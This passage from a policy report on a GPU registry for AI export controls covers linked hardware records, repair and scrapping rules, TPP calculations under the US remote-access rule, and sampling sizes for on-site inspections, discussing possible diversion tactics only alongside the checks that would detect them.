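Only the package's entry has an owner field, so the ownership records don't conflict when a tenant's GPUs sit in a landlord's rack. A group of GPUs linked by NVLink should be recorded as a label on each package's entry rather than as a parent entry, because an administrator can regroup GPUs without moving any hardware.

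A computer can check every filing against three rules:

1. **Every package has one parent at a time.** Two parents mean that two companies are claiming the same GPU, or that one company has counted it twice. No parent means that the GPU has dropped out of sight, which is why a shipment has to count as a parent. Each link needs a start date and an end date so that the computer can look for overlaps and gaps.
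2. **No identifier appears twice.** The check should include closed entries, so that nobody can reuse the number of a scrapped GPU. It should also compare the maker, the type of part and the number together. An MI300X reports the number of its first input-output die as its own, and a check on the number alone would reject every honest filing that listed both.
3. **Parent and child records agree.** If a package's entry names a board, that board's record must list the package, and the reverse.

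The third rule is useful only if the two records come from different filings. The registry should take the board's original contents from the board maker and the package's current parent from the holder. If a distributor then removes a GPU without reporting it, the mismatch appears when the buyer files. A database designer would normally store the link once and generate the other side automatically, which saves space but means the two records can never disagree.

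These rules only compare paperwork with other paperwork, so dummy servers like those in the Supermicro case could still pass all three.

### One compute tray, filled in

The table shows the links for one GB200 tray, with invented serial numbers and shortened UUIDs.

| Record | Parent | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Rack EXRACK0042 | Example site, hall 2 | EXTRAY0613 in slot 21, and 17 other trays |
| Tray EXTRAY0613 | EXRACK0042 | EX24100731, EX24100732 |
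| Board EX24100731 | EXTRAY0613 | GPU-5f0c1a72, GPU-a81e36d0 |
| Board EX24100732 | EXTRAY0613 | GPU-27d4b95f, GPU-c3906e18 |
| Package GPU-5f0c1a72 | EX24100731 | Two compute dies, eight memory stacks |
| Package GPU-a81e36d0 | EX24100731 | Two compute dies, eight memory stacks |
| Package GPU-27d4b95f | EX24100732 | Two compute dies, eight memory stacks |
| Package GPU-c3906e18 | EX24100732 | Two compute dies, eight memory stacks |

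If the operator moves the tray to rack EXRACK0043, the operator updates the tray's parent and slot, and both racks' lists of contents. The boards and packages need no edits, because the computer finds their location by following the links upward. If the operator forgets to take the tray off the first rack's list, the third rule fails and the software prompts the operator to correct it.

If the operator sells the tray, four registered parts change owner. The operator can file one form that names the tray, and the software turns it into four transfers. This gives the operator most of the convenience of registering servers, while an official can still trace each GPU if the buyer later splits up the tray.

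Suppose another company, short of hardware before an inspection, registers a board of its own and lists GPU-27d4b95f as a part. The GPU is now listed under two boards, so the software flags both companies within seconds. An official can ask each company for a signed answer from that GPU, and only the one with access to it can supply one. If one GPU from a failed pair goes to a workshop, the same links between GPUs and boards show which one left.

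### Cost compared with a flat list

The simplest alternative is a flat list, with one row for each package and no other records. For 100,000 GPUs in NVL72 racks, the flat list has 100,000 rows. The linked registry adds 50,000 boards, 25,000 trays and 1,389 racks, for a total of about 176,000 records. If each record takes a kilobyte, the linked registry needs only about 176 megabytes of storage.

The work of collecting the data matters more. Most of that work falls on companies that already have the data, because a server maker that tests a machine before shipping can read every GPU's number and save it with the tray's serial number. Older or mixed fleets would take more work, since somebody would have to run the commands and match the results to labels. At the earlier error rate of one in a thousand, the linked registry would have about 176 faulty records instead of 100. But the third rule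 would catch many of the mistyped links, whereas a flat list has nothing to check its entries against.

The comparison is less favourable when each module carries only one GPU. A fleet of 100,000 H100s on such modules would need 100,000 board records and 12,500 server records in addition to the package records, more than twice as many entries as the flat list. The regulator could reduce this by storing the module's serial number as a field in the package's entry, but it could then no longer track a module after somebody removed its GPU.

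The main thing a flat list can't show is empty hardware. If an operator sells the GPU baseboards from 30 servers, it deletes 240 rows, and the servers disappear from the list too. In a linked registry, the servers remain, recorded as empty, so an inspector who finds them running knows not to count them. The same applies to a stripped board that a workshop has put back on sale under its old label.

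A flat list also repeats the address in every row. If the company moves all 1,389 racks to a new building, it has to change 100,000 rows instead of 1,389 records. A script can do this quickly, so the extra labour is small, but if it misses some rows, those GPUs will still be registered at the old building.

A regulator short of time could start with the flat list, provided that every row includes the serial numbers of the board and the server. Software could later use those columns to build most of the missing records, except those for boards and servers that were already empty when the list began, because no row would include their serial numbers.

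## Recording repairs, replacements and scrapped parts

A registry's links are correct when they are filed, but the next repair makes at least one of them wrong. The work of keeping them up to date depends on how often technicians replace parts. Operators publish many figures on faults that interrupt training but few on replacements, and one rate can be several times the other.

### Interruptions and replacements

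The best-known figures come from Meta's 2024 report on training its Llama 3 model. In 54 days on up to 16,384 H100s, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions and blamed 148 on faulty GPUs and 72 on the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory. If Meta had replaced one GPU after each of those 220 interruptions, its annual replacement rate would have been about 9%. The real rate was probably lower, because a restart clears many faults and one bad GPU can stop a job several times before anybody removes it.

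*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives later figures from Meta for a larger job on about 32,000 GPUs, which had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. Of the 678 interruptions classified, 214 came from the GPUs' memory, circuits or cooling. With eight GPUs per server, that is equivalent to about 3% of GPUs a year. Another 122 involved devices on the server's internal PCIe connections, a group that includes both GPU and disk faults, so the true rate could be as high as 5%. Some machines were also counted many times, with seven servers accounting for 37 interruptions from corrupted numbers.

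Data on Blackwell GPUs are scarcer. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report by Lablup, which makes software for running GPU clusters, covers 504 B200 GPUs over 55 days. The operators recorded 17 failures, ten of which had an NVIDIA error code that pointed to a GPU. For all ten, the standard remedy was to restart the program, reset the GPU or reboot the server. Counting all ten as replacements would give an annual replacement rate of 13%, even though few or none of the GPUs may have left the building.

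*DumpsterCluster* (2026) reports the replacements made in a small cluster of 128 old V100 GPUs. In one year, the cluster had 58 incidents and its operators replaced eight parts: five CPUs, two network cards and one GPU. The paper gives a 6.25% annual "device failure rate", but that figure is all eight parts divided by the number of GPUs.

| Cluster | What the operator counted | Yearly rate if each count meant one new GPU |
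|---|---|---|
| 16,384 H100s, Llama 3 | 220 interruptions from GPUs and their memory | 9% |
| About 32,000 GPUs, Meta | 214 interruptions from GPUs and their memory | 3% |
| 504 B200s, Lablup | 10 GPU faults | 13% |
| 128 V100s, *DumpsterCluster* | 1 GPU replaced | 0.8% |

Only the last row is a replacement rate, and it is based on a single GPU. An unsigned research note, *Terrestrial GPU Annual Failure Rate*, estimates that 2.5% to 6% of H100-class GPUs need physical replacement each year. Much higher rates usually measure something other than replacements. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's hardware failure rate of 2–5% a month. That would be 24–60% a year, so it presumably includes servers with any kind of fault.

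There is no good public replacement rate for NVL72 racks. Patel and Nishball (2025) wrote in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* that the copper connections at the back of the rack were still unreliable after extensive testing, and that the tools for diagnosing them were poor. That could lead to more swaps even when no GPU is faulty, because a technician who can't tell whether the tray or the cabling is bad may well try another tray. TweakTown reported that NVIDIA's warranty payments rose from $81 million in 2024 to $894 million in 2025, but the total covers many products and can't be converted into a number of GPUs.

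A regulator could reasonably plan for 5% of GPUs to fail each year and treat 9% as a cautious upper figure. A fleet of 100,000 GPUs would then need 5,000 to 9,000 replacements a year, or about 14 to 25 a day. At 5%, roughly 19% of four-GPU trays would have at least one GPU fail each year, nearly twice the rate assumed earlier for testing whether a rack keeps its identity.

Replacements in some years can also be far above the average. Titan, a US supercomputer that ran for nearly seven years, had 18,688 GPUs, and its operators had replaced roughly 8,500 of them by early 2017, according to Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues. They couldn't replace the rest because NVIDIA no longer made the part, so they chose the GPUs that seemed most likely to fail. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) counts three rounds of rework. A registry therefore needs a way to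 file thousands of replacements at once.

### One failed GPU, from rack to scrap

Suppose GPU-5f0c1a72, in the sample tray EXTRAY0613, stops responding. The operator first resets it and reboots the tray. If neither helps, a technician replaces the whole tray, which is the field-replaceable unit here, with a spare. Semiconductor Engineering's *Data Centers Need High Reliability Semiconductors* explains that a technician can swap a failed tray while the rest of the rack keeps working, and that NVIDIA recommends running jobs on 64 of the rack's 72 GPUs and keeping eight in reserve.

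The failed tray usually goes back through the company that built the server. Under NVIDIA's *GPU Expert Support* terms, NVIDIA helps find the fault, but the customer arranges the return with the server maker. The return needs a return material authorisation (RMA), the maker's agreement to take the part back. NVIDIA then tries to reproduce the failure and find its cause, according to *RMA Process*, its 2023 guide to returning its data-centre GPUs.

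A replacement part often arrives before the old one is sent back. NVIDIA ships the new part first to customers with advance replacement, who must return the old one within ten days of the delivery. *Reverse Supply Chains in Semiconductor / IC Industry* (2026), a set of unsigned research notes and so a weak source, reports that in practice replacements can lie unused for weeks or months because the team whose programs run on a rack won't let anyone shut it down. It also reports that repaired parts go into a common stock of spares, and from there to whichever customer needs one next.

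The table shows what happens to the identifiers at each of these steps, assuming that the UUID is in the GPU package. A regulator would still have to confirm that.

| Step | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Operator resets the GPU or reboots the tray | All permanent identifiers | Possibly the driver's board ID |
| Technician swaps the tray | The slot's chassis serial number, slot number and tray index | The tray number, two board numbers, four UUIDs and four certificates found in that slot |
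| Operator ships the old tray | All identifiers of the tray and its parts | The tray's parent, from a rack to a shipment |
| Repairer fits a new Superchip | The tray number and the other board's identifiers | One board number, two UUIDs and two certificates |
| Repairer solders a new package to the old board | The board number | One UUID and one certificate |
| Repairer moves a good package to a new board | Its UUID and certificate | The board number |
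| Maker sends the repaired tray to another customer | All identifiers of the tray and its parts | Owner, site, rack and slot |
| Recycler destroys the failed package | Its identifiers, which nobody may use again | The entry closes |

The FRU part number is not in the table because it stays the same whenever a technician swaps like for like.

When the technician removes the tray, three working GPUs leave with the broken one. If every failure in a fleet of 100,000 GPUs led to a separate tray return, 15,000 to 27,000 working GPUs would pass through repair workshops each year. An operator with its own workshop could remove only the faulty Superchip and send one working GPU with each broken one. In both cases, a registry that recorded only the failed GPU would lose track of the working ones sent with it.

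### What each unit would have to file

The number of filings depends on the unit of registration and the part that technicians swap. The next table counts one line for each registered part that leaves and one for each that arrives. The last column assumes that 5% to 9% of GPUs fail each year and that each failure leads to one tray swap.

| Unit | Swap of one H100 module | Swap of one GB200 tray | Lines a year for 100,000 GB200 GPUs |
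|---|---|---|---|
| Compute die | 2 | 16 | 80,000 to 144,000 |
| GPU package | 2 | 8 | 40,000 to 72,000 |
| Board | 2 | 4 | 20,000 to 36,000 |
| Server or tray | 0 | 2 | 10,000 to 18,000 |
| Rack | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros occur because the registry collects no information. After an H100 module swap, a registry of servers would have no record of the removed module, which might be in a repair shop, a skip or another country.

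With linked records, an operator that registers packages would still report only the two tray movements. The repairer would file a separate report if it changed what is inside the tray. The operator would file 10,000 to 18,000 reports a year, or 27 to 49 a day, the same as for a registry of trays. If a clerk spent five minutes typing each one, the busier fleet would need about four hours of work a day. A technician with a barcode scanner could file them in much less time, and many operators already log swaps in their maintenance software.

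### Rules for each event

A workable set of rules could look like this.

| Event | Who reports it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Swap within a site | Holder | Same day in its own log, within 7 days to the registry |
| Arrival of a spare or replacement | Holder | 7 days, whether or not it is in use |
| Dispatch to a repairer or another site | Sender | Before the part leaves |
| Arrival from another holder | Receiver | 3 days |
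| Change of board or package | Repairer | Before the part leaves the workshop |
| Destruction | Recycler and last holder | 7 days |
| Loss or theft | Holder | 1 day after discovery |

**Deadlines.** A long deadline saves little work and gives a dishonest operator an excuse for missing GPUs. With 14 to 25 swaps a day, an operator that files weekly has about 100 to 170 unreported swaps at any time. If it filed quarterly, it would have 1,200 to 2,200, and it could tell an inspector who found several hundred GPUs missing that the reports were not yet due. A one-day deadline for every swap would produce more mistakes, because technicians often try several parts before they find the faulty one. The same-day log gives inspectors a current record and lets the operator correct it before filing.

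The deadlines should apply only to things the holder controls. *SIGMA* (2025) found that repair time on one cluster of about 2,000 accelerators depended mainly on the outside servicing schedule. A rule requiring parts to be returned within 30 days would therefore punish operators for their suppliers' delays. A fairer rule would require an expected return date, and a short explanation if the part is not back by then.

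Spare GPUs need the same entries as GPUs in use, because they have the same computing power once installed. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) projected that large systems would need 5–20% extra capacity to cover GPU failures. A fleet of 100,000 would therefore need 5,000 to 20,000 more GPUs. This is well above the 2% stock of spare trays that Lenovo recommends, although much of the extra capacity would be installed and running. According to NVIDIA's *Enterprise Support Services*, customers can also buy spares for DGX systems from distributors and manage them on site, so some spares will arrive without a corresponding failure.

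A spare in a running rack can respond to a challenge like any other GPU. A spare in a sealed carton can't, and the holder could fairly object to opening every carton each month. The holder could instead test each spare on arrival and then, every quarter, test a few that the regulator picks at random. Each replacement needs its own entry from the day it arrives, and its arrival must not close the entry for the failed part. Otherwise an operator that had received a replacement but not yet installed it would have two GPUs and one entry.

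If the package is the registered part and a workshop moves it to a new board, its entry should stay open and the workshop should report the new board number. Closing the entry and opening another would give a smuggler an easy way to obtain a clean record. The workshop should request a signed answer from the GPU before and after the work, if the GPU can still give one. An A100 can't sign, so the workshop would have to compare UUIDs and photograph both boards. The workshop must also report the stripped board as empty and deface its label, so that nobody can sell the board as a working GPU or use its number for a dummy.

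If the workshop instead keeps the board and fits a different package, the board number stays the same but the registered part is new. The old package remains on the record until somebody accounts for it.

**Repair abroad.** According to the *Reverse Supply Chains* notes, much of the current repair work is done in Asia and Mexico, with more than a week in transit each way. If a tray spends 60 days in the repair channel, the fleet of 100,000 GPUs would have about 820 to 1,480 trays there at any time, holding 3,300 to 5,900 GPUs, which is too many for an official to treat each one as a suspected diversion.

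The repairer should therefore become the recorded holder when the part arrives, while the owner stays the same unless the maker has taken the part back in exchange for a replacement. Before dispatch, the sender should name the repairer, the country and the expected return date. If the part is beyond repair, its entry should stay open until the repairer supplies proof of destruction. A registry could require repair in the country where the part was in use. This would make checks easier, but smaller countries would have no authorised workshop. The same notes mention a new repair line in Dallas, due to open in July 2026, so requiring domestic repair might become practical for American data centres.

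Commercial terms can't replace these rules. NVIDIA requires customers to tell it when they move hardware under support, but the purpose is to get replacements to them quickly. Under its advance-replacement terms, it pays for shipping if the customer uses an approved carrier and the goods are cleared for export. For networking hardware, NVIDIA's *Enterprise Solution Support* treats a customer that keeps the old part for more than ten days as having bought the replacement. That protects NVIDIA from a loss but leaves the customer with both parts. If a server maker offered similar terms for GPUs, a smuggler could claim a failure, pay for the replacement and export the "failed" GPU.

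### Proof of destruction

An entry should close only when the hardware can never compute again, and a failed GPU can often be repaired. The registry therefore needs two states, "retired" for a part its holder has stopped using and "destroyed" for a part nobody can use again. A retired part still has a holder and a location, and the holder must still report its sale.

A recycler scrapping a GPU should crush or shred the package itself, including the memory stacks, since a stack may outlast the compute die beside it. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) describes independent repair shops in China that salvage valuable silicon from the dead boards of banned GPUs. A recycler who drilled through the board but missed the package would leave such a shop the most valuable part.

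The harder task is to prove which package went into the shredder. A regulator could ask for any of the following:

- **The holder's declaration.** This costs almost nothing and is worth about as much, because the holder is the party with a reason to lie.
- **A recycler's certificate with serial numbers.** It adds a second signature, but if the recycler only copies numbers from board labels, it can certify the wrong packages.
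- **Video of each package, with its cooler off.** This shows that something of the right shape was destroyed. It takes time, and the package may have no visible serial number.
- **The ECID, read by the maker before destruction.** This gives the best evidence if the test port still works, but it requires sending the part back.

Returning the part to the maker is probably the best default. The maker already wants it for failure analysis, can compare the ECID with its production records, and has little to gain from a false report by one customer. Operators sometimes destroy failed disks on site to protect their data, but they have much less reason to do this with GPUs, because high-bandwidth memory loses its contents when the power goes off.

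For parts that don't go back, random checks would keep the cost down. Suppose a recycler receives 1,000 packages that a holder reports as dead, and 50 of them are worthless substitutes. An inspector who picks 60 at random and has their ECIDs read has a better than 95% chance of including at least one substitute. The inspector must choose before the shredding starts, because afterwards they could establish little more than the total weight of the fragments.

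Similarly, a licence exception in US export rules lets exporters send certain replacement parts abroad one for one, on condition that the user destroys or returns each old part. A registry could attach that condition to a particular package number, which an inspector could then check.

### China's repair market

In China, a broken GPU can be valuable enough to repair. Reuters interviewed two of the roughly dozen firms there that repair restricted NVIDIA GPUs (republished by BNN Bloomberg as *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms*, 2025). One firm, which has a test room that can hold 256 servers, said it repaired up to 500 AI chips a month and charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) for each. The other said it could repair up to 200 a month, for about 10% of the GPU's original price. Their services include repairing boards, diagnosing memory faults and replacing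 broken parts.

NVIDIA can't legally repair or replace restricted products in China. Elsewhere, it usually replaces a GPU that fails under warranty, sources told Reuters. The repair shops' orders suggest that customers are using restricted products without approved support, although an NVIDIA spokesperson called doing so a "nonstarter, both technically and economically".

Old hardware has also become more valuable since then. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reported in June that five-year-old A100 servers had tripled in price in China, to as much as $82,000. If such a server has eight GPUs, that is about $10,000 per GPU, including its share of the chassis. At the 2025 repair prices, a trader could pay several thousand dollars for a dead A100, have it repaired and still make a profit. A scrap dealer elsewhere would probably pay less.

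The interviews cover GPUs that had already reached China and worn out there, so they don't show that operators in other countries sell GPUs to these shops after reporting them as scrap. They do show that the skill, the customers and the price are in place, and an operator that tried this today would face no registry check. Under a registry, this route would be attractive because it needs no false buyer or dummy server. The operator would only have to close the GPU's entry as "failed", and nobody would look for the GPU again.

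Repair volumes could also provide a rough check on smuggling estimates. At full capacity, the two firms would handle 8,400 GPUs a year. If 5% to 9% of the GPUs in China needed repair each year, their repairs alone would imply a stock of 93,000 to 168,000 GPUs. The estimate is loose because the firms gave their maximum output, older GPUs fail more often, and the same GPU may come back several times.

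### How a false failure report would show

A missing return is the clearest sign. If an operator reports 500 failed GPUs and the maker receives 430, the operator has to produce the other 70 or prove that they were destroyed. The comparison has to use package numbers, because otherwise an operator could send back 70 old GPUs from another source to make the totals agree. The maker's test results also help. One return with no fault is ordinary, but if most of an operator's returns work, the operator is either bad at diagnosis or claiming replacements it doesn't need.

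Failure rates are a weaker test. At a 5% annual failure rate, a site with 10,000 GPUs would have about 500 failures a year on average, and the number would usually vary by chance by up to about 45 either way. A hundred false reports would stand out, but 20 would not. Honest sites also differ in cooling, workload and age, so the regulator should compare GPUs of the same model and age. It should also ask the maker about known defects before accusing anyone, because a case like Titan's would otherwise look like a huge theft.

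The pattern of failures within a site may be more revealing, because genuine faults tend to recur on the same machines. On Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a job, although some of those decisions were precautions. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) also found that machines with earlier failures were more likely to fail again, even after repair. A seller would prefer healthy, recent GPUs, so it would probably report false failures across machines with no history of trouble, perhaps soon after delivery or just before an inspection.

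Error records can support or weaken a claim that a GPU has failed. According to NVIDIA, the GPU's lifetime count of memory errors persists through restarts, and on the Ampere generation (2020) and later its software doesn't let an operator clear that count. Another field records the total time the driver has been running. A GPU that supposedly wore out after three weeks of use with no recorded errors deserves a closer look. However, Lablup examined 751 measurements around ten GPU failures and found none that consistently gave warning across the different types of fault, so a lack of recorded errors doesn't prove that the claim is false. These records also appear to be in the board's memory, in which case they would stay behind if a workshop moved the GPU package to another board.

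The operator could also invent the error records after the event. Daily readings it had already sent to an outside service would be much harder to change, so a regulator should ask for the readings from the weeks before the reported failure as well as the final error message.

Finally, a destroyed GPU should never sign another attestation response, so the registry should keep the certificate fingerprints of closed entries and ask NVIDIA and other attestation services to report any match. If a GPU recorded as scrapped passed a check in a rented server two years later, the regulator could trace it to the operator and recycler who had certified its destruction. This would not detect GPUs that buyers kept offline. For those, the regulator would still depend on the return records and on what the recycler had allowed inspectors to examine before shredding.

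## Totalling the compute and checking it on site

When the reports of repairs and scrapped parts are up to date, an official can find out how many GPUs a holder has by counting its open entries. But the number of processors is a poor guide to computing power, even within one company's range. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, the successor to the GB300, holds 72 GPUs. NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPX rack, which it sells for producing chatbot replies quickly, holds 256 language processing units (LPUs) but has only about a sixth to a quarter of the NVL72's total processing performance (TPP).

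Counting racks is worse. NVIDIA describes a complete Rubin installation of 40 racks, in which 1,152 GPUs fill only 16. The other 24 hold LPUs, CPUs, storage and network switches.

To get a useful total, the regulator has to multiply the number of packages of each model by that model's TPP, then add up the results. Product names make it easy to miscount the packages.

### What NVL72 and NVL144 mean now

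Patel and colleagues reported that NVIDIA decided in March 2025 to count dies instead of packages, so its first Rubin rack, with 72 packages, became the "NVL144". NVIDIA went back to "NVL72" in January 2026. Dion Harris, a senior director at NVIDIA, explains in CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) that the company was "just being consistent" with Blackwell.

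The larger numbers didn't disappear. NVIDIA has since reused them for other machines, and they now count packages.

| Name | Meaning in March 2025 | Meaning now |
|---|---|---|
| NVL72 | 72 packages in one rack | The same |
| NVL144 | 72 Rubin packages in one rack | 144 Rubin Ultra packages in one Kyber rack |
| NVL576 | 144 Rubin Ultra packages in one Kyber rack | 576 Rubin Ultra packages in eight racks |
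| NVL1152 | 288 packages in one Kyber rack (a rumoured version) | 1,152 packages in eight Kyber racks, for the later Feynman generation |

In *Nvidia*, a review of the company's March 2026 conference, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026) also list an NVL288, which would join two Kyber racks with copper cables.

A purchase order for ten NVL576 systems could therefore mean 1,440 packages or 5,760, depending on its date. The NVL144 is less of a problem for now, because the new machine with that name isn't on sale. James (2026), in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*, attributes the delay to problems with the rack's midplane. An NVL144 in a delivery record from 2026 is most likely a Rubin NVL72 under its old name.

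The registry's form should ask for the number of packages in a separate field, so that officials don't have to work it out from dates. The registry's software should flag any filing where that number doesn't fit the hardware model.

### Calculating TPP

BIS (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security, introduced TPP in an export rule that took effect in November of that year. The formula is:

**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation**

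MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, which is most of what the chip does when it runs an AI model. Data sheets count this as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS usually equals the advertised teraflops. The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies.

Whoever does the calculation must also add up the performance of all the processing units on the integrated circuit, take the highest result if the chip works with several bit lengths, and use the speed for "dense" calculations. NVIDIA often advertises the speed with "sparsity", which is twice as high because the chip skips half the numbers in a fixed pattern. Patel and colleagues say that nobody uses this feature.

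The H100 module runs at 989.4 dense teraflops with 16-bit numbers, and multiplying by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,830. Somebody who copied the advertised 1,979.81 teraflops by mistake would get about 31,680. The original plug-in card, also called an H100, runs at about 756 teraflops and has a TPP of about 12,100, so the registry needs the part number as well as the name.

The GB200 figure comes from CRN Asia, which reports that a Rubin NVL72 reaches 3.6 exaflops with four-bit numbers, five times as much as the Blackwell rack. The Blackwell rack therefore reaches 720 petaflops, or 10 petaflops (10,000 teraflops) for each of its 72 packages. Multiplying 10,000 by four, the number of bits, gives a TPP of 40,000.

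The last column below shows how many packages fit within 12,000,000 TPP, the limit in the US rule on remote access to computing power.

| Processor | Dense speed | TPP per package | Packages within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq 3 LPU | 1.2 petaflops at 8 bits | 9,600 | 1,250 |
| H100 module | 989.4 teraflops at 16 bits | 15,830 | 758 |
| GB200 GPU | 10 petaflops at 4 bits | 40,000 | 300 |
| GB300 GPU | 15 petaflops at 4 bits | 60,000 | 200 |
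| Rubin GPU | 35 or 50 petaflops at 4 bits | 140,000 or 200,000 | 85 or 60 |
| Rubin Ultra GPU (planned) | 100 petaflops at 4 bits | 400,000 | 30 |

Rubin has two TPP values because NVIDIA quotes 50 petaflops for inference (running a finished model) and 35 for training. In 2025, before NVIDIA gave separate figures, Patel and colleagues described the 50 petaflops as dense. One Rubin rack has 10,080,000 TPP at the lower value, which is within the limit, and 14,400,000 at the higher value, which exceeds it. Regulators can't leave that choice to each operator, so they should publish one TPP figure for each chip model.

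TPP is also a fairly crude measure. It doesn't count memory, so an H200 has the same TPP as an H100 despite having much more memory. The GB300's extra TPP comes from faster four-bit arithmetic, which is little help to a developer who trains with 16-bit numbers. A registry should therefore record the number of chips of each model as well as the total TPP, so that officials can recalculate the total if they later adopt a better measure.

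### Applying the 12,000,000 limit

For years, US export controls covered the shipment of a GPU but generally not the rental of its computing power. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley, traces this position to an advisory opinion from January 2009. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows it. According to Morrison Foerster, an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the hardware to provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

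The rule can also apply long after the hardware arrives. If a data centre later takes on such customers, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires the owner, the operator or whoever makes the transfer to get a licence. Data centres that already served them above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027. The requirement doesn't cover commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media.

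The limit is equal to about 758 H100s, but whether 758 fit within it depends on how their performance is rounded. At 989.4 teraflops each, 758 modules have a combined TPP of 11,999,443, which is just within the limit. At 989.5 teraflops, half the rounded figure on NVIDIA's data sheet, they have 12,000,656 and exceed it.

With GB200s, the limit is 300 packages. Four NVL72 racks have 288 packages and 11,520,000 TPP, so an operator could add three compute trays and reach the limit exactly.

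The rule adds up the compute of linked data centres, which it describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose a company rents three NVL72 racks in one city and two in another to a Chinese customer. The sites provide 8,640,000 and 5,760,000 TPP, each within the limit, but their total of 14,400,000 exceeds it. A registry that recorded only an address for each GPU couldn't show whether the sites were linked, so the operator would have to declare the links.

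A registry also can't show who is using the hardware. If a data centre and all its linked sites have only 290 GB200 GPUs between them, they can't exceed the limit, whoever their customers are. But a site with 10,000 GPUs might rent 200 or 2,000 of them to Chinese companies, and only its rental records would show which. Officials may also have to decide how to count a customer who uses 600 GPUs for half of each day. Morrison Foerster says companies should raise the threshold and the method of aggregation in their comments to the bureau, which are due by 19 January 2027.

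### Errors from dies and partitions

The GB200 rack has 72 packages and 144 compute dies. An official who multiplies the number of dies by the TPP of a package gets 5,760,000 for the rack, which is twice the true figure. The official would then think that an operator passes the limit with its third rack instead of its fifth.

The opposite mistake is more dangerous because it hides computing power. If a published table listed 20,000 TPP per die and an official multiplied that by the 72 packages in each rack, eight racks would appear to have 11,520,000 TPP when they had 23,040,000. Either mistake would produce a fourfold error with Rubin Ultra, which will have four compute dies per package, according to The Decoder's *GTC 2026* (2026). The regulator can prevent both mistakes by publishing the TPP of the registered part and requiring operators to count that part.

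Software partitions can cause even larger errors. An operator can split an H100 into seven virtual GPUs, so a site with 109 H100s could list 763 devices. If an official gave each device the TPP of a whole H100, the site would appear to have about 12,080,000 TPP, just over the limit, when it had about 1,730,000.

A dishonest operator could also use partitions to hide missing hardware. One AMD MI300X can appear as eight devices. Suppose a server should have eight MI300Xs and the operator has sold seven. The operator could split the remaining one into eight and still produce a list of eight devices. An inspector who only counted the devices on the list would miss the sale. The inspector should match every device to a physical package, then count each package once.

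Partitions matter for rentals because a customer may rent only one. If officials counted each partition as a seventh of an H100, a customer would need to rent about 5,300 to reach the limit. That calculation belongs in the operator's rental records, since the H100 is still one package with one registry entry.

### How many GPUs to check

An accurate compute total is no use if the GPUs are no longer on site. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026), published by the think tank IAPS, describes on-site inspections as effective but labour-intensive and costly, and recommends saving them for high-risk exports. Inspectors therefore need to learn as much as possible from a few checks.

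US export rules already accept samples for a related purpose. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register allows case-by-case licences for sales of H200s and similar chips to China, with a limit of 21,000 TPP per chip. An independent laboratory in the United States must first test the chips' performance. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the laboratory can test a representative sample from each batch and that it picks the sample.

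Suppose that 1% of the packages on an operator's list are missing. If an inspector picks one entry at random, there is a 99% chance that the package is present. If the inspector picks *n* entries at random, the chance that all *n* packages are present is 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 5% at the 299th check, so 299 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing package.

| Share of packages missing | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
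|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of checks an inspector needs changes little with the size of the fleet. It is about 299 for 100,000 packages or for a million, and 258 for 1,000.

However, 1% of a fleet of 100,000 GB200 GPUs is 1,000 packages totalling 40,000,000 TPP, more than three times the limit in the November rule. The inspector would need about 1,000 checks to have a 95% chance of noticing that 300 packages were missing.

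### Why the sample should consist of packages

An inspector might prefer to check every GPU in four racks, which covers 288 GPUs, nearly as many as 299, with much less walking. But the result depends heavily on how the missing GPUs are spread among the racks. The table assumes a fleet of 100,000 GPUs in 1,389 racks, with about 1% missing.

| What is missing | Chance of detection with every GPU in four racks | Chance of detection with 299 GPUs from the whole list |
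|---|---|---|
| 1,000 single packages at random | 94% | 95% |
| One tray from each of 250 racks | 55% | 95% |
| The contents of 14 whole racks | 4% | 95% |

If the operator has emptied 14 racks, each rack the inspector picks at random has about a 1% chance of being one of them. Monthly visits to four random racks would have only a 38% chance of finding an emptied rack within a year. The inspector can't rely on noticing empty floor space either, because the operator could leave the frames in place or fill them with dummy servers, as in the Supermicro case.

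When the inspector picks packages from the whole list, each pick has a 1% chance of being a missing package, whether the operator took single GPUs or whole racks. This requires a list of packages. With a list of racks, the inspector would have to choose 267 racks for the same chance of finding one of the 14 missing racks. To find gaps smaller than a rack as well, the inspector would have to check all 72 GPUs in each chosen rack, or about 19,200 GPUs in total.

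The disadvantage is that inspectors would have to open trays in about 270 different racks to check 299 random packages. Recent GPUs can send signed answers over the network, so a reasonable plan would be to request signed answers from all 299 and then visit 59 of those, chosen at random. The visits alone would have a 95% chance of finding a problem that affected 5% of the fleet. They are necessary because even a timed reply can't prove which building a GPU is in.

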